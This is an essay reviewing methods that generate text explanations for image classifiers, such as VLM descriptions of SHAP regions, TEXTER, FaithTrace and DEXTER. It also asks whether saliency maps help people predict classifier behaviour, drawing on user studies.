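The marker's appearance can also affect a VLM's accuracy. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) asked nine VLMs questions about marked points, such as which of two was closer to the camera. Changing the marker's colour, shape, size or label position moved a model's accuracy by up to 21%, and no style was best for every model.

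Newer models seem less sensitive on average. *ActionLens* (2026) tested four VLMs with questions about a person marked with a coloured box in a video, then changed the box from red to blue. Average accuracy changed by about two percentage points at most, but the models gave the same answer for both colours on only 77.5% to 92.3% of the questions, depending on the model. Someone reading an explanation of one photo has a single answer, which may change with the marker even if the average over 2,000 questions is stable. It would be sensible to run the same region with two or three marker styles and keep only the details that appear every time.

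### Lists of regions with scores

A list can give the VLM exact numbers, which none of the pictures so far does. It can also include evidence against the label. For the waterbird, the list might read "bird 0.375, water 0.500, sky 0.025", with each region numbered on the photo.

Srivastava, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2025), in *VERITAS*, use scored regions to explain why a classifier judged a tiny image, 32 by 32 pixels, to be AI-generated. Their program first enlarges the image with a neural network, then divides it into patches. Each patch gets a weight, which is the sum of its Grad-CAM scores. A model that matches pictures with text compares the patch with descriptions of a possible flaw, such as a badly formed paw, and votes that the flaw is present, absent or irrelevant. The overall score for the flaw is:

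S = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of patch k and vₖ is its vote, which is 1 for present, 0 for irrelevant or −1 for absent. For example, if three patches have weights 6, 3 and 1 and votes 1, 0 and −1, then S is (6 + 0 − 1)/10 = 0.5. If S passes a threshold, a VLM called Molmo writes a description of the flaw.

The weights influence the text here because they help decide which flaws Molmo describes. But the program can find only flaws on its list. It's also unclear from a patch why the classifier gave it weight. A patch with a strange paw, for example, might have scored highly because of its background texture. Molmo may also describe a flaw that appears only in the enlarged image. Such a flaw can't have affected the classifier's decision, because the classifier worked on the original 32 by 32 pixels.

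The VLM used in the final step is also easy to mislead. To choose one, Srivastava and colleagues gave three VLMs the same images and prompts. For one picture of a car with misaligned body panels, Molmo placed the fault near the left front wheel arch, Qwen2.5 VL near the boot lid and Pixtral near the rear left wheel arch. It seems more likely that the models reported a misaligned panel because they were asked for one than that they found three separate faults in a very small image.

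A list of coordinates may not help a VLM much either. In *GroundBench*, Sattigeri (2026) asked three OpenAI models how to operate parts of 19 objects, such as a printer's button. When the prompt gave the part's location but not its name, GPT-5 chose the right action for 10 objects, no better than giving the same answer every time. The two smaller models each got 5 right. When the prompt gave the name but not the location, each of the three models got 13 or 14 right.

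The models could repeat the coordinates almost exactly, so they had clearly processed them as text. The name alone was probably enough to predict the action, since buttons are for pushing, and GPT-5 did equally well without the picture. The test is small, and none of the three models is recent. Still, a prompt such as "the region at these coordinates scored 0.5" seems a poor way to have a VLM describe what is there. A numbered outline or a crop for each item in the list would be safer.

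### Parts that the picture doesn't show

A VLM can also look at the right region and describe something that isn't in it. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine VLMs released in 2026 in *MissingBench-Verified*. They made 452 edited photos, each with one essential part of an object removed, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, and asked whether that part was visible. People who didn't know which photos were edited answered correctly for 98% of the edited ones.

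The VLMs did far worse, with scores ranging from 70.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 39.6% for the weakest model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 54.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol got 46.9%. On the original photos, all nine models were right at least 94% of the time. They recognise parts that are present, but they often also report an expected part that is missing.

The question named the missing part, which may have encouraged a "yes". However, the five models tested ranked in the same order on an open-ended version that didn't name it. The photos were also edited to look natural, while a masked image has obvious black areas, so a VLM may make fewer such mistakes with masked images. But masking also removes parts of familiar objects, so if only an eagle's head is visible and the prompt contains "bald eagle", the VLM might still mention its talons.

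Luo and colleagues then added a written report that a simulated detector hadn't found the part. Every model made fewer errors, but 44% to 85% of the original errors remained. A list of SHAP scores is also written evidence placed next to a picture. The VLM may cite the beak as a reason even if the beak's score is zero, because people usually mention beaks.

Short answers may be safer than long ones. *LatentLens* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether words or sentences fitted a region marked with a red box. GPT-5's judgments were more reliable for single words, because with full sentences it more often found connections that might not exist. A pipeline could therefore first ask the VLM to name each region, check the names, and then build a sentence.

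### Filling in a template

MorphoSHAP uses fixed sentences with words for only a few sizes and shapes, so its descriptions can't include invented details such as talons or portholes.

A fixed series of rules can choose the shape word. If the smallest rectangle that fits around the shape is more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide, the shape is "elongated". Otherwise, if it is close enough to a circle, it is "circular". If neither rule applies, the program simplifies the outline and counts the corners. Three corners make a triangle, four a rectangle, and five or six a polygon. Anything else is "complex". Because the circle test comes before the corner count, a stop sign would be "circular", since a regular octagon scores 0.95 on the usual measure of circularity and the cut-off is 0.82.

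The size word depends on how much of the image the shape fills. In the example by Prabhakaran and colleagues, 22% is "large", 8% is "medium" and 2% is "small". But the program takes the size from the largest shape of each type, even if another contributed more. Suppose a photo contains a small circle with a score of 0.30 and a large one with a score of −0.05. The total for circles is 0.25, so the program would cite "a large circular structure" as support for the label, although the large circle counted against it. The program could avoid this by using the size of the shape with the highest score.

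When no shape supports the label, the program names the background by elimination. This is also doubtful, because the program never hides the pixels outside its shapes and so has no score for them.

A template can still mislead, but anyone can find out why by reading the rules. The harder problem is that its descriptions are vague. "A large elongated structure" could be a wing, a branch or a strip of water, and a person checking whether the classifier relies on shortcuts needs to know which. The shape words may not be dependable either. For street signs, the MorphoSHAP paper reports rectangles as the most important shape 46.2% of the time in its text but 10.0% in its table.

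Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that users could replace the shape words with names from another model, including a VLM. The SHAP scores would still determine the regions and their order, and the template would still provide the sentence structure. The VLM would supply only a noun for each region. For the waterbird, this could produce "The prediction is mainly supported by water and a bird." The VLM could get a noun wrong, but a reader could check each one against the region's outline in the photo. The sentence would be less vivid than VALE's account of an eagle in flight, but it would mention the water.

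## Does the text report the classifier's reasons or only describe the picture?

In a pipeline like VALE, if two classifiers lead to the same label and cut-out, the VLM gets the same input for both, so its text can't reflect any difference in their reasons.

Giving the VLM the whole list of SHAP scores wouldn't solve the problem. Take two invented classifiers that both label a photo "bald eagle". Classifier A relies on the white colour of the head, and classifier B on the shape of the beak. The players are the head, the body and the sky. Covering the head hides its colour and the beak together, so A and B can give the same outputs for all eight combinations of visible parts. All their SHAP scores are then the same too. To tell the classifiers apart, someone has to change one feature of the head and leave the rest alone:

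| Version of the photo | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Head covered with grey | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Head recoloured brown | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Beak reshaped | 0.94 | 0.35 |

A text that gives the white head as the reason would be right about A and wrong about B, and nothing in the VLM's input shows which of them made the prediction. At most, the text can be faithful about where the evidence was. The words "white head" come from the picture, the label and whatever the VLM learned about eagles in training. Yang and Wang (2024), in *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, argue more generally that a VLM describing an image can't explain another model's inner workings.

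The VLM's guess may often be right. White heads distinguish bald eagles from most other birds, so an accurate classifier has probably learned to use them. But this holds only if the classifier relies on the features an expert would mention, and checking whether it does is one of the main reasons people want an explanation.

### A more modest claim

The best reply is that the text can be useful without giving the classifier's reasons. A heatmap shows a bright patch, and the text helps people recognise what is there, such as a part of a bird they can't name. On this view, "white head" describes the region and makes no claim about what the classifier used.

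A VLM can sensibly be used to describe the region that affected the classifier's output, but the text should not present that description as the classifier's reason. "The classifier chose 'bald eagle' because of the white head" overstates what the test shows. For the invented photo, an accurate version would be: "Covering this region with grey lowered the output for 'bald eagle' from 0.95 to 0.30. The region shows the bird's head, which is white, with a yellow beak. This test does not show which of these details mattered."

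The first sentence reports a measurement, so a program can fill in the numbers without a VLM. The second describes the picture, and anyone can check it by looking. It would be safer to have the VLM write the description without knowing the label, and to avoid phrases like "based on" and "focused on". Some readers will probably still take the description as the classifier's reason, because it appears under a label that needs explaining.

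The modest claim is enough when the reader only needs to know what the region is. If the region is water and the label is "waterbird", the word "water" already suggests a shortcut. The claim is much less useful for explaining how the classifier distinguishes two similar woodpeckers, because the reader needs to know which feature of the head mattered. To explain that, the text has to depend on more than the region and the label.

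### How to test the words

One test is to keep the photo and change the classifier. A researcher could train one classifier on photos in which only colour separates two species, and another on photos in which only shape does. If the text reports the classifier's reasons, it should differ between these two but stay much the same between two classifiers that use the same feature. The second comparison is needed because random text would also differ between the first two. If a VLM gets only the region and the label, and both are the same for the colour and shape classifiers, its text cannot show which feature each classifier used.

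A second test removes the feature that the text names and measures how far the classifier's output falls. Usually this means covering part of the image, which can't separate features that share the same pixels. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives the example of "snake body" and "scaly texture". Covering either one hides nearly the same part of the photo, so both phrases get nearly the same score. Relations between objects are also hard to remove this way.

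*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) rejects deletion tests altogether. It argues that nobody knows how to delete one feature completely without affecting others, and that the altered inputs may be so unrealistic that the classifier's output means little. I think that is too strict for a simple question about a large region, especially if several baselines give similar results. For colour or texture, though, editing the photo is clearly better than covering it. The edit can have side effects, so the researcher should also edit something the text doesn't mention and compare the two drops in the classifier's score.

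A third test is to replace the classifier's weights with random numbers and generate an explanation for the original label. The classifier can no longer recognize eagles, so a faithful explanation should stop making sense. In VALE, the peak point would land more or less arbitrarily. If the eagle fills 40% of the photo, the point would fall on it about 40% of the time, and the VLM would then describe the white head and brown body about as convincingly as before. No one appears to have published this test for a pipeline like VALE.

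Kumar and Ahuja ran a related check in which they randomised the explanation instead of the classifier. They studied methods that explain a classifier with "concepts", which are directions in the space of its internal activations, each with an importance. They started with a perfect explanation, made of the weights of the classifier's last layer, then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. A good measure of faithfulness should give a worse score at each step.

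Two existing measures failed. One still gave a perfect faithfulness score after the importances had become random, because it never used them. The other used a small trained network to reproduce the classifier's answers. In one version, the network's answers matched the classifier's 9% of the time for the perfect explanation and 98% of the time for the completely random one, so the match rate apparently depended on the network rather than on how faithful the explanation was.

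Kumar and Ahuja instead multiply each concept's strength by its importance, sum the results, and compare the totals with the classifier's real outputs for every class. By this measure, they found none of seven concept-based methods faithful. In an object-recognition task, even the best method put an average of about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The test is strict because it covers every class, while most users only want to know about the predicted one. But one method matched the classifier's top answer 99% of the time while misplacing 63% of the probability, so getting the label right is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

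The fourth test plants a shortcut, as in the red-dot experiment, and counts how many texts mention the dot, both for models that learned to use it and for models that didn't. The dot has its own location, so a region-based pipeline has a fair chance of finding it. A harder test would plant the shortcut inside the object, for example by giving every bird of one species a slightly redder beak.

### Taking the words from the classifier's features

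Some methods avoid the problem by starting from the classifier's internal numbers. Just before its last step, a typical classifier has turned the photo into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight for the class and adds up the results:

output for class c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + a constant

Here the z's are this photo's features and the w's are the weights for class c. This is the raw output, before the classifier converts it to a probability. Two classifiers with different reasons will usually have different features and weights, even if their labels and heatmaps match. We still need a way to translate the numbers into words.

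Text-To-Concept, a 2023 method, uses CLIP to match a classifier's features with phrases. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on hundreds of millions of captioned images so that a picture and a matching caption get similar vectors. According to Yamauchi and colleagues, Text-To-Concept uses photos without captions to fit a linear formula that converts the classifier's features into CLIP's image vectors. It can then compare a photo's converted features with any set of phrases and return the closest matches.

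The difficulty is that a classifier's features can include things that don't affect the label. For a photo that a classifier labelled "cat", Text-To-Concept returned "cushions". A made-up example with only two features shows how this can happen. Suppose the features are 3 for whiskers and 5 for cushions, and the weights for "cat" are 2 and 0. The whiskers add 3 × 2 = 6 to the output and the cushions add nothing. But the feature vector points more towards cushions, with a cosine similarity of 0.86 against 0.51 for whiskers, so "cushions" is the closer phrase. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.)

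#### Learning from the class names

Sammani and Deligiannis, whose method explained the turtle labelled "volcano", translate in the opposite direction. The classifier's last layer has one list of weights for each class. They train a small network to turn the text "an image of a tench" into the weights for "tench", and likewise for the other 999 classes. Training takes about 10 seconds. The network can then convert any other text into the same form, for comparison with a photo's features. They deliberately avoid CLIP's text encoder because it has already learned from images.

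GPT-2, a small language model, proposes 512 candidates for each next word in a sentence. The program checks which of them bring the sentence closer to the photo's features, then adjusts GPT-2's settings to favour those words. The program generates 20 sentences and keeps the one that CLIP scores as the best match for the photo. One explanation takes about 35 seconds.

The sentences can be informative. For a jellyfish image, the text mentioned a glow, and the researchers then found that most jellyfish in the training photos were glowing. In other cases, the text described the general scene. For a photo labelled "pill bottle", it mentioned caffeine, glass jars and garlic powder.

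The translation learns from 1,000 class names, which is a weak basis for words like "glow" that aren't classes. Sammani and Deligiannis tested it by training it on 900 classes and using photos of the other 100. The right class came first among all 1,000 for 33% of the photos with ResNet-50 and 3% with ViT-B/32, a transformer. When the program chose only among the 100 new classes, the figures were 51% and 33%. These results are far better than chance, but a user can't tell whether a strange word comes from the classifier or from a translation error. With BEiT, another transformer, the top phrase for a tench, a fish, was "10 legs". The researchers think the model mistook the fins for legs, but the cause could also be a bad translation.

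The published scores don't show whether the sentences are faithful to the classifier's reasons. On ResNet-50, the method got a CLIP-Score of 30.6, against about 28.5 for systems trained on a large set of example explanations. CLIP-Score uses the CLIP model to measure how well a text matches an image. Here the image is the original photo, so good descriptions of it score well. The method also used CLIP-Score to choose the best of the 20 sentences, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

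Another measure does involve the classifier. An image generator draws a picture from the sentence, and the researchers compare the classifier's features for that picture with its features for the original photo. The new method scored 0.708 for ResNet-50, against 0.703 to 0.710 for the trained systems. It did worse for BEiT, with 0.372 against 0.427 to 0.440. Each trained system has the same CLIP-Score for every classifier, so it apparently used the same sentences for all of them. Sentences that weren't specific to a classifier therefore did as well or better, which suggests that this measure also mostly reflects how well a sentence describes the photo.

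Yang and Wang use example pictures instead of a translation. A language model lists the attributes of a class in a tree, from general to specific, and a search engine or image generator supplies 5 to 30 pictures of each. The classifier turns these into feature vectors, and the explanation for a new photo lists the attributes whose pictures have features most similar to the photo's. When a classifier mistook a white shark for a killer whale, the tree included "fins", which both animals have, and "wide tail flukes", which sharks lack. However, a picture of an attribute also shows other things, so a photo may match the "fins" pictures because both show the sea.

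### TEXTER

TEXTER, the method that Yamauchi and colleagues developed, tries to remove the cushions before any translation into words. It works in three stages.

First, it uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the label and keeps the top six. In the two-feature example, whiskers would score 6 and cushions 0.

Next, it synthesises a "concept image" that shows what those six features respond to. It starts with an artificial image and changes it over 512 rounds to make the six features as strong as possible, while keeping some statistics of natural photos. For the cat, the concept image emphasised the spots where the whiskers grow.

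Finally, the classifier processes the concept image, and TEXTER converts the resulting features with the same kind of linear formula as Text-To-Concept. It compares the converted features with 130 phrases and returns the closest three. A language model writes 100 phrases from the class name alone, and a VLM writes the other 30 from the photo and the class name. For the cat, TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

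The concept image has to contain what the classifier relied on, so Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the classifier gave it the original label. ResNet-50 did so for 92% of the images, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%, because each of its features mixes several things. The researchers therefore added a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the features as a longer list of numbers, where most are zero and each nonzero number ideally stands for one thing. This raised the transformer's figure to 99% but lowered ResNet-50's to 83%.

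#### What the scores measure

The table compares the phrases from TEXTER with those from Text-To-Concept and with phrases picked at random from the same bank. All the numbers are for ResNet-50. The last row comes from the researchers' later paper.

| Test | Random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Score against TEXTER's concept images (100 photos) | 0.2050 | 0.2073 | 0.2271 |
| CLIP-Score against the original photos (1,000 photos) | 0.3079 | 0.3174 | 0.3108 |
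| Restoring the named regions (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Removing the named regions (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |
| Top phrase points away from the label (1,000 photos) | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% |

The first row, the paper's main result, is partly circular because TEXTER used CLIP to choose phrases that matched its own concept images, and the test then used CLIP to measure how well the phrases matched those images. The second row compares the phrases with the original photos. Text-To-Concept does better there, as expected, because it chooses phrases to match the photo. Each method does better on the images it used to choose its phrases, so neither row shows which method explains the classifier better.

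The region test in the appendix is more independent. CLIPSeg, a segmentation model, outlines the part of the photo that matches each phrase, and the researchers restore or remove those parts and measure the classifier's output for the label. TEXTER did best on both the restoring and removing tests for all five classifiers. Its lead was small for ResNet-50 and largest for a version pretrained with the DINO method, where restoring regions scored 0.549, against 0.508 for random phrases.

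The photos in this test can show several objects, and the bank combines the phrases for every class the classifier predicted. But phrases for the same class often refer to the same object, so CLIPSeg may outline much the same area whichever phrase it gets. This is the problem of shared pixels again, and it may be one reason random phrases did nearly as well. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving "cat body" and "striped pattern" as an example.

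The paper also compares explanations across classifiers for the same photo and label. For a goldfish, the explanations for two ResNets included phrases like "bright orange coloration", while the one for a DINO-trained transformer included "glass aquarium". A heatmap could also show that difference, since the aquarium is a separate region. For a Bedlington terrier, the explanation for ResNet-50 described the silver-grey coat, while the transformer's described a sheep-like face and narrow muzzle. Those features would be harder to separate on a heatmap. A faithful text should capture differences like these, but the paper doesn't recolour the coat or replace the aquarium to confirm that the classifiers relied on them.

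#### Measuring influence directly

The last row of the table comes from FaithTrace, a newer method by the same researchers. It asks how the output for the label would change if the photo's features moved slightly towards a phrase. If the last layer is a weighted sum, the answer is:

influence = w · v

Here w is the class's weight vector, and v is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction that makes the features more similar to the phrase. FaithTrace calculates this score for all 130 phrases and returns the highest-scoring ones. Unlike a region test, it can give different scores to "snake body" and "scaly texture".

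By this measure, TEXTER's top phrase pointed away from the label for a quarter of the photos with ResNet-50 and for 62.5% with the DINO-trained transformer. FaithTrace's rate was about 4% with both models, but a low rate was almost guaranteed because FaithTrace picks phrases using the same measure. Yang and Wang's test of faithfulness has a similar flaw, since it measures a distance that their method reduces when it refines the tree.

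Random phrases pointed away from the label 85.5% of the time, even though they were all written to describe it. The cat example suggests why. With features of 3 and 5 and weights of 2 and 0, "whiskers" has an influence of 1.71 and "cushions" has an influence of −1.71, although cushions have no effect on the output. Making the features more similar to "cushions" makes them less similar to "whiskers", which lowers the output. A negative score therefore doesn't show that the feature itself lowered the output.

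Influence also measures what would raise the output, which may differ from what actually raised it. If the whisker feature were 0 instead of 3, "whiskers" would get a higher influence than before, 2.00, even though whiskers would contribute nothing to the output. FaithTrace could therefore name a feature that is typical of the class but missing from the photo.

This matters for the paper's most interesting example, in which a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron and FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background misled the classifier, because most training photos of little blue herons show wetlands. They may be right, but a language model wrote most of the phrases after receiving the name "little blue heron", and "wetland habitat" would probably raise the heron output for many photos of birds, wherever they were taken. Replacing the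 background of the jay photo would test the explanation.

### DEXTER

The methods so far explain one photo at a time. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to write a report on everything a classifier associates with a class. The method needs only the classifier, with no photos.

DEXTER starts with a sentence with gaps, "a picture of a … with … and …". A language model fills the gaps, an image generator turns the sentence into an image, and the classifier processes the image. DEXTER then adjusts the language model's input so that the words it fills in raise the classifier's output for the class being explained. After up to 5,000 rounds, it has 50 images that the classifier assigns to that class. GPT-4o mini writes a caption for each image, and a second copy turns the captions into a report that ends with a verdict on whether the class is biased.

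DEXTER was applied to a classifier trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds, using photos in which most waterbirds were on water and most landbirds on land. It found the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. None of these words describes a bird, so the classifier had clearly learned to use the background as a shortcut.

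Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to group the training photos by background, then retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training, so the words had clearly identified a real problem. One rival method reached 92.4%, but it needed the training photos to find the groups.

#### A planted bias

Carnemolla and colleagues also tested the reports on a known bias. They trained classifiers to tell whether a face belonged to someone aged 20 to 29 or 50 to 59. One training set overrepresented men among the younger people and women among the older ones, and the other was balanced.

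For the younger group, the reports correctly identified some bias in the biased classifier and no significant bias in the balanced one. However, the report on the biased classifier first listed possible biases in skin tone and facial features, which nobody had planted. It mentioned the planted bias last, as a "slight focus on the overrepresentation of male subjects". A developer who didn't already know about the planted bias might well have investigated skin tone first. The extra findings could reflect the classifier, patterns in the image generator's output or GPT-4o mini's built-in associations about bias, and one pair of reports isn't enough to tell which.

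The study with 100 crowd workers doesn't resolve this. In one part, which tested the images rather than the text, the workers compared synthesised images with heatmaps of the classifier's features. They more often found a match in meaning or context for DEXTER's images, and a match in shape, texture or colour for an earlier method's images.

In the other part, people rated the reports for accuracy, clarity and ease of interpretation. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5. Reports on the biased classifier averaged 4.2 and 4.1 for the two age groups, and those on the balanced classifier averaged 3.9 for both. But the researchers had told the raters about the biases in the training data, so the ratings show that people found the reports consistent with what they already knew, not that the reports would have helped them discover it. A better test would withhold that information and ask people which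 classifier each report described.

The reports were also similar to ones that the same pipeline generated from the real training photos, with an average similarity of 0.90 (the maximum is 1). Some of that similarity is expected, because any two reports about the faces of people in their twenties will have a lot in common. The results table doesn't include the similarity between the reports on the biased and the balanced classifier, which would be the useful comparison.

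In a more direct test of the text, the researchers added the most prominent feature from each report to the image generator's prompt, and the classifier's output for the class rose. Adding a feature, unlike removing one, leaves no grey patches or holes in the image. But adding stripes to a picture of a tiger would raise the output of almost any tiger classifier. If a report is specific to one classifier, its features should raise that classifier's output more than features from a report on a different classifier do.

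### What these methods cost

KernelSHAP and a VLM can explain any classifier that returns its outputs, including one that a company offers only over the internet. The methods that take words from the classifier need access to its internals. Sammani and Deligiannis's method needs its features and last-layer weights, and TEXTER and DEXTER also need its gradients. A hospital that bought a closed X-ray system probably couldn't use any of these three methods without the manufacturer's help.

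They also need more preparation or computing time. TEXTER fits its linear formula on a fifth of ImageNet's training photos and must also train its sparse autoencoder on the classifier's training photos. DEXTER takes about 10 minutes per class on three high-end graphics processors, so a report on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week.

The vocabulary is limited too. DEXTER can only use words shared by the vocabularies of its language model and its image generator. TEXTER can only return phrases of one to three words from its bank. Yamauchi and colleagues advise treating uniformly low similarity scores as a sign that the right phrase may be missing. For the horse photos with a source tag, a language model asked for the visual features of a horse would be unlikely to suggest "text in the corner". The VLM that is given the photo might, but it contributes only 30 of the 130 phrases.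 If it doesn't mention the tag, TEXTER has to return another phrase, such as "flowing mane".

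## Do highlighted regions help people understand the classifier?

Along with the text, readers usually get a picture, such as a heatmap or a cut-out object, which could teach them something about the classifier even if the text doesn't help. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on what these maps are for, which makes it hard to test whether they work. User studies of the maps measure quite different things, often under the same name, "interpretability".

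### Preference, recognition and prediction

In some studies, people say which picture they prefer or how they feel about it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated maps on statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." In other studies, people see only the highlighted part of a photo and try to name the object.

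In prediction studies, people predict what the classifier will do with new images, which is called forward simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also describes counterfactual simulation, in which people must change one input to get a different answer from the model.

The waterbird classifier shows why we can test people's understanding of a classifier only by asking them to predict its output. Suppose one map correctly highlights the water and another wrongly highlights the duck. Most people would probably prefer the wrong map, because it marks the thing named in the label. They would also find it easier to name the object from that map, since a patch of water could come from a photo of a boat. But only the correct map could help them predict that the classifier will probably fail on a duck in a car park.

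Prediction tests can also fail if the classifier is nearly always right, because people can name the object themselves, assume the classifier will agree, and score well without learning anything. A good test therefore needs plenty of photos that the classifier gets wrong and a comparison group that doesn't see the maps.

### What people like and what they recognise

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP, which scores nested shapes instead of pixels, in a user study with 43 participants and 150 photos, each from a different ImageNet class. For each photo, participants saw one heatmap next to a masked version of the photo and answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure". The masked photo showed either MorphoSHAP's most important shape or an equal area of the pixels another method scored highest.

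Participants then saw the whole photo with its correct label and the heatmaps from all four methods. They picked the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

| Method | Object named correctly | Chosen as best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT (colour-based tree) | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP (rectangles) | 81.6% | – |

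The three preference figures add up to 99.9%, so they are probably shares of all the votes, with almost none for PartitionSHAP.

Preference and performance clearly disagree. People chose MorphoSHAP about four times as often as Grad-CAM, but they named slightly more objects correctly with Grad-CAM. The study had 976 trials, or about 244 per method, so the two-point gap between these methods amounts to about five answers and could easily be chance. The eight-point gap between MorphoSHAP and PartitionSHAP is harder to explain that way. (The number of trials is itself puzzling, since 43 people with 20 photos each would make only 860.)

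Prabhakaran and colleagues also report that people decided fastest with MorphoSHAP, at a median of 6.78 seconds, and conclude that it was the easiest to use. But their statistical test found no significant difference in decision times.

They call the naming task forward simulation, but participants had to name the object in the photo, not predict the classifier's answer. SAM could cut out the main object without any classifier, and people would probably name it just as well. The preference question mentioned accuracy, but participants could judge it only by the photo and the correct label. A map that covered the labelled object would seem accurate whichever parts of the photo the classifier had used.

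Sun and colleagues measured only preference in their study of Explain Any Concept, which uses SAM's segments as players. They recruited six graduate students in relevant fields and used 200 photos, half from ImageNet and half from COCO. Three students looked at each photo and picked the most understandable of eight explanations, shown in random order.

At least two of the three students agreed on 184 of the 200 photos, and on 137 of these (74.5%) they preferred Explain Any Concept. DeepLIFT came second with 13. If the students had picked at random, two or more would have agreed on only about 69 photos, so the preference was real, at least among these six people. They spent about 27 seconds on each photo, long enough to form an impression of eight pictures but not to think much about the classifier.

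In one photo of a train, Explain Any Concept highlighted the whole train, while the other methods highlighted scattered pixels, a fragment or the entire image. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanation is faithful to the classifier as well as easy to understand. But *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) includes a map which suggests that a classifier can also recognise trains by the rails. Highlighting only the train would be easy to understand, but it would wrongly explain how such a classifier recognised the image.

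#### Which object does the map point to?

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, came closer to testing whether people can read a map. They studied maps for models such as CLIP, which match pictures with text. Given a photo of a horse and a dog and the word "sheep", these maps often highlight one of the animals anyway, because the vectors for related words point in partly the same direction. The researchers fix this by removing the part of the "sheep" vector it shares with related words.

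Two hundred people each judged 30 heatmaps, some with the fix and some without. Every photo contained at least two kinds of object. People were asked, "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?", and could choose either of two objects in the photo or "None of them". The fix made people more accurate and more confident, and they rated the fixed maps more highly after learning the right answer.

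Based on the reported statistics, the fix accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in accuracy, compared with about 15% for the choice between five ways of computing the map. It explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence, so it seems to have raised people's confidence less than their accuracy.

This is a better test than naming an object from a cut-out, because people have to use the heatmap to choose between two visible objects. But it counts the word given to the model as the right answer. If the model matched "horse" to the grass in the photo, a faithful map would highlight the grass, and anyone who sensibly answered "None of them" would be marked wrong.

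### Early prediction experiments

In an early test of saliency maps, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used the maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Alqaraawi and colleagues then tested directly whether 64 people with a technical background could predict a classifier's output. For each of 14 new photos, participants predicted whether the classifier would detect a cat or a horse. They saw 12 similar photos with the classifier's results, including some mistakes. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each of these examples, but nobody saw one for the new photo, so they had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

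People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer per 14 photos. The maps didn't make people more confident.

Both groups overestimated the classifier's accuracy. They predicted that it would be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on 6 of the 14 photos (42.9%). Their predictions were correct 79.4% of the time when the classifier was right, 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it missed one.

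The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of mistake, 49.2% and 43.8%. These are probably the results for people with maps, since combining them with the 79.4% gives an average of 60.6%, almost exactly that group's score. If so, nearly all the benefit came from photos the classifier got wrong, especially those where it missed an animal, though people still scored below the 50% expected from guessing on both kinds of mistake.

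The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the classifier used. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map could highlight, such as legs or a tail, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. People with maps mentioned colour and background less often. This could be harmful if the classifier's mistakes come from poor lighting or low contrast, which don't belong to any one region. A map also can't highlight something that is absent, so it reveals little about why the classifier missed a horse.

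#### When the maps helped

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that Colin and colleagues published in 2022. After five training examples, participants predicted a classifier's answers for seven new photos. One group had saliency maps, another had no explanation, and a third had maps that were computed without the classifier and marked whatever stood out in the photo.

Real maps helped with two of the three sets of photos, one from a biased classifier for huskies and wolves and one that was hard for untrained people to classify. They didn't help with the third set, which came from ImageNet. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) report in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* that Grad-CAM in particular helped with only one of the three classifiers.

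This pattern makes sense. People wouldn't expect a husky classifier to use the background, so a map that highlights it gives them new information. In an ordinary ImageNet photo, the map often highlights the object people were already looking at, which doesn't explain why the classifier gets one photo of that object right and another wrong.

Predictions were worse with the maps computed without the classifier than with no maps. A pipeline that always outlines the most obvious object could have the same effect when the classifier relies on something else.

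In *HIVE*, another study from 2022, how well a Grad-CAM map covered the object didn't indicate how well people could judge whether the classifier was right. People with the maps predicted better than chance, according to Kares and colleagues, but this is weak evidence that the maps helped, because people may be able to do that with only the photo. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, calls chance perhaps the weakest comparison. It also found that other types of explanation usually worked better than saliency maps. Example images, for instance, were more helpful when the AI was right about an unfamiliar picture.

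### What newer studies add

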